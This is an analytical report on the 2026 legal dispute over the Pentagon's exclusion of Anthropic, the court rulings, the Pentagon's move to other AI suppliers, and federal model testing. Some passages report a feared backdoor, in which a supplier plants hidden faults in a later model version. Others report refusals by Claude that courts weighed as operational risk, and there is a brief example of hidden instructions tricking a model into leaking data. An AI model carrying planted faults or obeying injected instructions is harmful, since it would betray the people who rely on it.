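Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, between December 2025 and early March 2026. His argument about weapons was mostly technical. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes" and that he wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations.

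Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and that a promise to stay within the law would therefore give Americans too little protection. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

If the problem with autonomous weapons is reliability, the limit on them should end once a model is reliable enough. Better models wouldn't fix the problem with surveillance and might make it worse. Anthropic's position was also never purely technical, since it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

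Anthropic could also point out that its usage limits had been in place for two years, during which government customers gave it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic was no longer the right one.

The Pentagon's case starts with who should decide how the military fights. Congress, the courts and elected officials already set limits. A supplier's policy adds a second set of rules that no voter chose and that someone has to interpret in hard cases. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer responding to an attack may not have time to call.

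The Pentagon also worried about the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse some tasks. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave in every situation by inspecting it, and each new version of Claude is newly trained. Michael argued that a supplier that strongly objected to some military uses could build hidden faults into a later version.

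Pentagon officials could cite two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Later, while talking to a Pentagon software supplier, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The details make both incidents look less serious. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its own partners to fix the problem. Michael didn't name anything Anthropic had done to stop the military operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to the operation. Still, a commander could reasonably want a supplier to settle such questions in advance, and the existing contract terms evidently hadn't settled them.

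### The ultimatum and the designation

Both sides argued their case publicly in early 2026. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled abuses in democracies, and discussed the subject in an interview in February. Newspapers reported on the talks, quoting people familiar with them.

On February 24, Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the limits.

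Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, calling Anthropic "radical left" and "woke". The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase out the technology.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post on X and ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this meant that a military supplier couldn't buy Claude even for work unrelated to its military contracts.

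The supporting paperwork came after these announcements. On Monday, March 2, Michael completed a four-page memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". He gave four reasons:

- It insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had asked for an "approval role" in military operations.
- It had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- Its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

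Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days.

Michael was still negotiating. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws. Each lets him exclude a supplier from certain technology contracts, including as a subcontractor. He must first find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The laws differ in ways that turned out to matter:

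| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
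| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation ruled unlawful on August 27, 2026 | Exclusion upheld on September 25, 2026 |

It isn't obvious why the Pentagon needed either law, since it can normally just stop buying a product. Its lawyers said that ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This is a real issue, because the Pentagon was using Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. But Michael's memo didn't mention it, and ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has suspended or barred.

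On March 9, Anthropic filed one case in each court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, supported it in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. So did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior military officers.

### Judge Lin's rulings

The district court case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On March 26, she issued the preliminary injunction that led GSA to restore Claude. The injunction blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, but it didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude.

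On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, ruling without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She held that a supply chain risk under section 3252 involves covert acts by an adversary, such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. If that were enough, any supplier that asked difficult questions or bargained hard could count as an adversary of the United States.

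She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But the government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts. The two usage limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

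The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic would probably alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. The Pentagon's lawyers eventually conceded that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

The Pentagon had also made procedural mistakes. Its own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth was supposed to discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress, but he did not.

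Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo listed the company's behavior in the press as a reason for the designation, and Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology the day after Amodei's public statement. She also thought the government's behavior was inconsistent with its stated security concern. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before the designation, and Michael still wanted a deal a day after it.

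The government replied that it wouldn't have kept negotiating if its real complaint had been Anthropic's speech. Lin thought the negotiations supported the opposite conclusion. She believed officials were willing to make a quiet deal with the company once they had made an example of it in public. Her reading is plausible, although the email could also mean that Michael hoped Anthropic would give in and so remove the problem.

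The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic, and it didn't try to defend the ban.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies on one claim because they had not made a final decision to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

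Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On April 8, a three-judge panel there refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict.

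Anthropic disputed that its losses would be limited. It told Lin that if all the government's measures took effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and that its total 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about the government's actions. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

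At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. On September 25, they upheld the exclusion, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk that the 2018 law covers. He wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He added that the dispute over the military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

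Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority mainly feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The majority also thought judges should not make this choice, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

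On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

Henderson disagreed, writing that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin had made much the same distinction between open limits and hidden sabotage, though she was interpreting the older law.

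### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers a risk from "any person". The government's task was therefore easier in Washington, where it didn't have to show that Anthropic was hostile.

But the phrase "any person" only determines who can pose a risk. An openly stated restriction isn't sabotage or data theft, so the majority's reading has to rest on broader words such as "otherwise manipulate". The examples before that phrase suggest a narrower meaning, since sabotage and malicious changes both involve an intent to do harm. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's discussions show which threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported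 Anthropic in court, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the definition and leaves contractors uncertain.

The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin was reviewing the president's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's order to private companies, neither of which looked like a normal response to a risk in military software. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, and a government's refusal to buy a product is much easier to defend than an order telling others not to buy it.

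They also disagreed on notice. Lin found no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, and noted that the company saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 decision, which faulted the Pentagon for labeling Hesai a "Chinese military company" without first letting it respond. But the 2018 law has an explicit exception for urgent cases, and the majority accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear from Anthropic later.

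Lin thought the government was mainly punishing Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was reacting to the rejected contract term. The different laws don't explain this disagreement about motive. The same secretary made both decisions within days of the same argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the reasons the D.C. Circuit described also came largely from an under secretary's memo, probably Michael's.

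Lin has the better evidence about Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which are full of attacks on the company's ideology. The majority's explanation is more convincing for a narrow decision not to use Claude, since the Pentagon had privately demanded "any lawful use" months earlier. But the memo's complaints about the press are hard to explain if only the contract term mattered.

### What is in force now

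The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under section 4713 has remained in force since March. It allows the Pentagon to refuse contracts with the company and to bar subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work. Lin blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her ruling still applied on September 25, according to ABC News. Civilian agencies can therefore keep buying Claude.

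Defense contractors have less certainty. The government's lawyers told Lin that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. They said it would not even stop them from using an ordinary Claude license to write software for a Pentagon system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors can probably still use Claude for unrelated work, but these assurances covered only section 3252, the law under which Anthropic won, and don't settle how far the Pentagon may go under the 2018 law.

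Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic's existing contracts were canceled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled them after the designation, but the government's lawyers argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

Neither case is finished. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same panel or the full court. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice the law requires.

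The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but a divided panel and a conflicting ruling in California should help Anthropic.

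On April 2, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would also appeal the August ruling, but it's unclear whether the government has done so.

### Where testing came into the dispute

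The dispute was over limits on the use of Claude, and the Pentagon did not base the designation on a poor test result. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth did not say on February 24 that Claude was unsafe or insecure, and the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2.

Testing helped Anthropic in court. Before the Pentagon uses a new version of Claude, it and outside cloud companies test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. Lin cited them as a reason to doubt that the company could get hidden faults past the Pentagon, and the government offered no evidence that they were inadequate. But these were the Pentagon's own checks on a product it planned to use, so they don't show that working with CAISI protected Anthropic.

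Anthropic's safety work counted against it when the D.C. Circuit's majority treated Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence that the model might fail during a military operation. Government evaluators who test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, by contrast, treat a refusal as a safeguard that worked. A company that strengthens its safeguards to satisfy evaluators could therefore make its model less attractive to the Pentagon, unless it also offers a version like Claude Gov.

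The dispute also disrupted work with agencies involved in testing. After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders and told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models. Lin didn't specify in the ruling whether the halted work included the nuclear testing. Offices in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, removed Anthropic's products from their systems.

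Anthropic nevertheless kept cooperating with the government. It briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before releasing it outside the company in April, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Around the same time, news reports cited by Lin said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. In September, the Pentagon was still defending its right to exclude the company, and Hegseth celebrated the D.C. Circuit's decision in a post that began "Confirmed".

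## How the Pentagon replaced Claude

According to officials and contractors, the Pentagon took about seven months to move its classified work from Claude to models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and others. Few of the new suppliers had an announced testing agreement when they agreed to do classified work.

### Where Claude was in use

Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that draws on a vast amount of classified data to help commanders find and prioritize targets. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built in, was doing this in real time for the US campaign in Iran. The military planned to keep using Claude there until it had a replacement, so for a while the Pentagon relied on Anthropic in a war while calling the company an unacceptable threat.

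Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, complained in early March that officials had accepted "dozens of restrictions" on models that were "baked into" some of the military's most sensitive work. Before the break, a senior official told Axios that the Pentagon would need an "orderly replacement" if it dropped the company (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

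To replace Claude in a military system, engineers have to disconnect it from each piece of software that uses it, one at a time. The new model must pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Staff who have used Claude for months know which mistakes to watch for, but every model makes different ones, so they then have to learn the new model's. An expert told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

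Two things made this change easier than most. The Pentagon already had prototype contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and xAI had reached a deal for classified use of Grok by February 23, four days before Anthropic's deadline. The Pentagon could also keep Maven and change only the model. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that people who build applications on its software choose which model to use.

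### The timetable

According to Breaking Defense, Michael reported the first progress on March 17, saying the Pentagon had deployed OpenAI's models "in the last few weeks" and that Gemini was next. He expected minimal disruption because "the workflows are very similar". Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told the defense publication Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

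The Pentagon had new models available before it had finished moving its work to them. In June, it was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael said that month that the department was about two-thirds of the way through.

The deadline seems to have slipped by four weeks. The 180 days the Pentagon gave its staff in March would have ended on September 1, and the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by that date, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). But MeriTalk gives September 29 as the deadline for the Pentagon and its contractors as a whole. It's unclear why the dates differ. Judge Lin's August ruling didn't stop the replacement of Claude, because she left the Pentagon free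 to choose another supplier by lawful means.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work. His two estimates suggest that the move slowed, with two-thirds done in the first three or four months and less than a quarter in the next three.

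The Pentagon probably met its target, or came close. Sankar said on CBS on October 11 that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). But Sankar is a supplier, and he may have been describing only the Palantir systems that Michael said had moved months before. There was also at least one reported exception to the ban, the NSA's use of Mythos in the spring.

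### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth ordered Anthropic's exclusion. Sam Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions.

OpenAI says it still bars the military from using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits resemble those that ended Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate contract to use OpenAI's technology, according to CDO Magazine (2026).

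OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as contract terms. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it says its models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those on a drone). OpenAI runs the safety system around the models, including classifiers that check whether users are crossing its limits. It also says it isn't supplying models with their "guardrails off".

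Keeping a model off drones makes the model harder to build into an autonomous weapon, but analysts can still use it through the cloud to help rank targets, much as Maven's users did with Claude.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has more technical control over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic had over Claude. Despite Michael's warnings about interference by Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted a safety system that OpenAI runs and updates. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or the contract may restrict when the system can block a request.

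The public can't check this, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section before it gave the February 27 contract to The Intercept. Another clause lets OpenAI place its engineers with military commands to help staff use its models. The papers released for Google and xAI have no oversight section, but the government hadn't yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which could contain one.

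In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms that it hadn't offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February and May. The answers would help show whether the Pentagon objected to the limits themselves or to the company asking for them.

### The eight companies of May 2026

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to run their AI on its classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements cover networks for secret data, known as Impact Level 6, and networks for the most highly classified information, which officials informally call Impact Level 7. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

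Some of the eight companies make models, while others mainly provide the computers and cloud services on which models run. The table shows which of the eight had announced an agreement with CAISI.

| Company | Main contribution | Announced testing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models | August 2024 |
| Google | Gemini models | May 2026, through Google DeepMind |
| SpaceX | Grok models, through xAI, which it now owns | May 2026, through xAI |
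| Microsoft | Cloud services | May 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services | None |
| Nvidia | Nemotron models, which anyone can download | None |
| Reflection | Open models, none of them released by July 2026 | None |
| Oracle | Cloud services | None |

Of the eight companies, only OpenAI had an announced testing agreement before May. xAI reached its first deal for classified work more than two months before its testing agreement. Reports of Google's classified deal also came out in the last days of April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. A testing agreement therefore can't have been a condition of classified work. The missing agreements matter less for Amazon and Oracle, which the Pentagon mainly needed as hosts. They also matter less for Nvidia, because CAISI can test its downloadable models without an agreement.

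Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, is the oddest choice because it had not publicly released a model, so outsiders had nothing to test. Warren asked what criteria the Pentagon had used to pick it and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Her question about Trump Jr. is not evidence that such a discussion took place.

The announcement made the agreements sound more final than they were. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson said some companies were already on contract but others were still finalizing the details. The Pentagon didn't say when each company's models would be available or how much it would pay, if anything. OpenAI's and SpaceX's models were already in military use, and the Washington Examiner reports that the new agreements extended them to everyday operations.

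Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Warren cites a New York Times report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard. Anthropic could hold out more easily while the Pentagon had no other model on its classified networks.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified AI use, in December 2025 for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude.

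ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini in the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both are approved for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. The ChatGPT version handles document-heavy work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Claude never ran on GenAI.mil, so the new models didn't replace it there. They arrived nearly nine months after the launch, which shows how slowly the Pentagon can add even a supplier it wants to an unclassified platform. By Michael's account, the Pentagon moved Maven off Claude in less time, probably because it had a deadline and was fighting a war.

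Many people have used GenAI.mil, but they may not use it heavily. By May, more than 1.3 million people had written "tens of millions" of prompts. Even just under 100 million prompts would average fewer than four per person per week. The Pentagon also said users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. In September, however, one official complained to DefenseScoop that they could not build agents on the platform or use it inside an email inbox. The Pentagon may define an agent more loosely than the official does, or the features may vary between users.

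### What the change cost

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published what it cost to replace Claude. The full cost would include engineers' time, new security reviews, retraining, and running two models side by side during the change. The Pentagon was able to change suppliers within months, but without those figures it is unclear whether the change was cheap.

The evidence on performance is mostly opinion. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". He had a strong interest in the move looking like a success. Maven had also stopped using Claude months earlier, so the users were probably comparing new ChatGPT models with an old version of Claude. In March, Michael had said that Claude was particularly good at coding.

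Newser's *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026) reports that former Pentagon officials and military technology suppliers told Reuters they didn't want to give up Anthropic's systems, which they thought were better than the alternatives. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned Axios that the military could lose some of the benefit of its operational experience with AI if the dispute made it harder to get the best technology.

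One official told DefenseScoop that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the slowness on features missing from GenAI.mil, and Claude would have had the same limits on that platform.

A better measure would be to give the old and new models the same military tasks and compare their accuracy, speed and refusals. Warren asked Hegseth what internal testing the Pentagon does to compare models for a particular use. The Pentagon's public statements about the move don't include results from such a comparison.

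### One supplier or a small group

Michael has said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month or even every week. Pentagon staff would have been stuck with a worse product if their only supplier had fallen behind. Having several models solves that problem and prevents any one company from halting the work by refusing a contract term.

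The Pentagon still depends on a small group of AI suppliers. It was able to drop Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted its terms and had models that could do similar work. If all three raised their prices or insisted on the same limit, switching between them wouldn't help. This is less likely than trouble with a single supplier, since the companies compete, but the Pentagon would have far fewer alternatives.

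Open-weight models, which a customer can download and run on its own computers, make the Pentagon somewhat less dependent on its suppliers. Sankar says the Pentagon now uses some, including Nvidia's Nemotron. A supplier can't easily withdraw a model that the customer already has, although it can stop releasing better versions. How much this protects the Pentagon depends on whether open models are good enough for its hardest tasks.

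The Pentagon replaced the model but kept Maven, the Palantir software around it. Sankar says that customers' wish to change models freely has been driving Palantir's commercial growth, so the company benefits when models are easy to replace. Constantin (2026) reports in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* that Palantir was still working with Anthropic in November. The Pentagon therefore depends less on any one model developer than it did in February, but the switch didn't reduce its dependence on Palantir.

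## How testing entered civilian purchasing in 2026

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, the civilian government's testing and purchasing offices, CAISI and GSA, began to work together formally. In a memorandum announced on March 18, 2026, CAISI agreed to help evaluate the models on USAi, GSA's platform for trying out and comparing AI. GSA also wrote a right to test models into its AI contracts. Neither step requires a company to let CAISI test its models for dangerous abilities before selling to an agency.

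### The memorandum between CAISI and GSA

In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform that offered agencies free chat, coding and document summary tools. GSA said at launch that agencies could use it to measure how different models performed and find their weaknesses before deciding what to buy. USAi came with dashboards and usage data, but an agency also needs well-designed tests to tell whether a model's answers are right.

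CAISI will help design those tests. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help GSA and other agencies evaluate performance, security and functionality in federal employees' actual work. GSA adds that CAISI will supply testing tools, advise on how to choose and interpret benchmarks, and help with hands-on tests. The two bodies also plan to write guidelines and checklists any agency can use.

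Advice on benchmarks can help an agency test models on the work it needs done. If an agency wants a model to summarize benefit applications, a high score on a public science exam is weak evidence that the model will do it well. The agency would learn more by taking a few hundred old applications, having staff list the facts each summary must contain, and counting how many each model omits or gets wrong. It would also need to know whether the gap between two models is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same test.

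Testing on USAi differs from CAISI's national security testing because it is meant to check whether the normal product does an agency's work well and securely. The two may overlap on security. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a document to trick a model into revealing an agency's data, which would worry both an evaluator and a buyer. Neither announcement specifies which security problems the USAi tests will cover.

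The announcements also don't mention a pass mark or require agencies to consult the results before they buy. GSA presents the work as a way to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA didn't respond to questions about how it currently evaluates models, what its scoring rubric would look like and whether it would publish the assessments. An agency could still choose one model over another because of a USAi result, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

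The memorandum was probably the first formal agreement between GSA and CAISI. GSA didn't mention CAISI when it launched USAi, and neither announcement in March refers to an earlier agreement. But the White House had already given CAISI a related task in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations. NIST also wrote that the partnership would "further" CAISI and GSA's work on such resources, so their staff may have been cooperating informally. The memorandum came seven months after GSA's first near-free AI deals, so it can't explain them.

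Nineteen days before the agencies announced the memorandum, GSA had removed Claude from USAi on Trump's orders, for reasons unrelated to any test. CAISI was therefore about to help compare models on a platform that no longer included Claude, even though Claude's developer, Anthropic, was one of CAISI's first testing partners.

### The May 2026 testing agreements

On May 5, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, Google and xAI already had OneGov deals and Pentagon contracts. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST says the new terms reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, but it doesn't list the changes. The agreements'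 stated aims, which give some idea of the new emphasis, include sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and understanding "the state of international AI competition". In 2024, NIST had emphasized research on measuring and reducing risks.

Anthropic kept its testing agreement even though the Pentagon had excluded the company two months earlier and other Commerce Department offices had removed its products. The agreement also survived a change of leadership at CAISI. Axios reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out as head of the center after four days, and that Chris Fall replaced him. The testing relationship seems to have been largely separate from the government's decisions about whether to use Claude.

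One day before the announcement, news reports said the administration was considering closer oversight of AI, including government clearance of new models. The three new partners may therefore have been trying to prevent mandatory rules, the defensive motive that Ball and Frazier suggest. But the negotiations had probably started before those reports, so the reports can't be the whole explanation.

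CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May, but NIST doesn't break down that total by company or say which agencies saw the results, so it is weak evidence about purchasing. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks to write harder and more realistic tests. But classified results would be of little use to a civilian purchasing officer without the right clearance.

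### GSA's right to test what it buys

GSA published the first draft of a standard contract clause for AI on March 6, 2026, a week after it dropped Claude. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government run automated tests on a supplier's AI system "at any time using its own benchmarks" and would have required suppliers to provide the tools to do so. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose.

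The government kept this right in the final clause, but GSA changed much of the surrounding text after companies and other groups objected. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March draft with a June revision. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (from the law firm Wiley Rein) describe the final version, which became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

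| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor supplies AI or uses it to do the work | A language model processes government data, with some exceptions | The government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the government's "unbiased AI principles" | The contractor must ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
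| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must "maximize the use of" US-controlled models | Limits on origin and control, with exceptions for some open models and components |
| Suspending use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

These rights differ from a testing agreement in when the tests happen and what the evaluators receive. GSA's March draft covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so officials would be testing the version their own staff use, with its safeguards in place. The tests would also happen after the government had contracted to buy the product. A supplier could lose the government's business over a poor result, but it doesn't have to pass a test to get the contract.

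The testing terms also don't favor CAISI's partners, because the government can test any supplier covered by the clause. GSA's March draft didn't mention CAISI. It let officials request documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to managing AI risks, but a supplier could write that documentation without giving CAISI access to a model. CAISI is already advising GSA on benchmarks for USAi, so it could eventually help write the benchmarks that GSA uses to enforce the clause. A company that knows CAISI's methods might then be better prepared, but GSA hasn't announced such a role.

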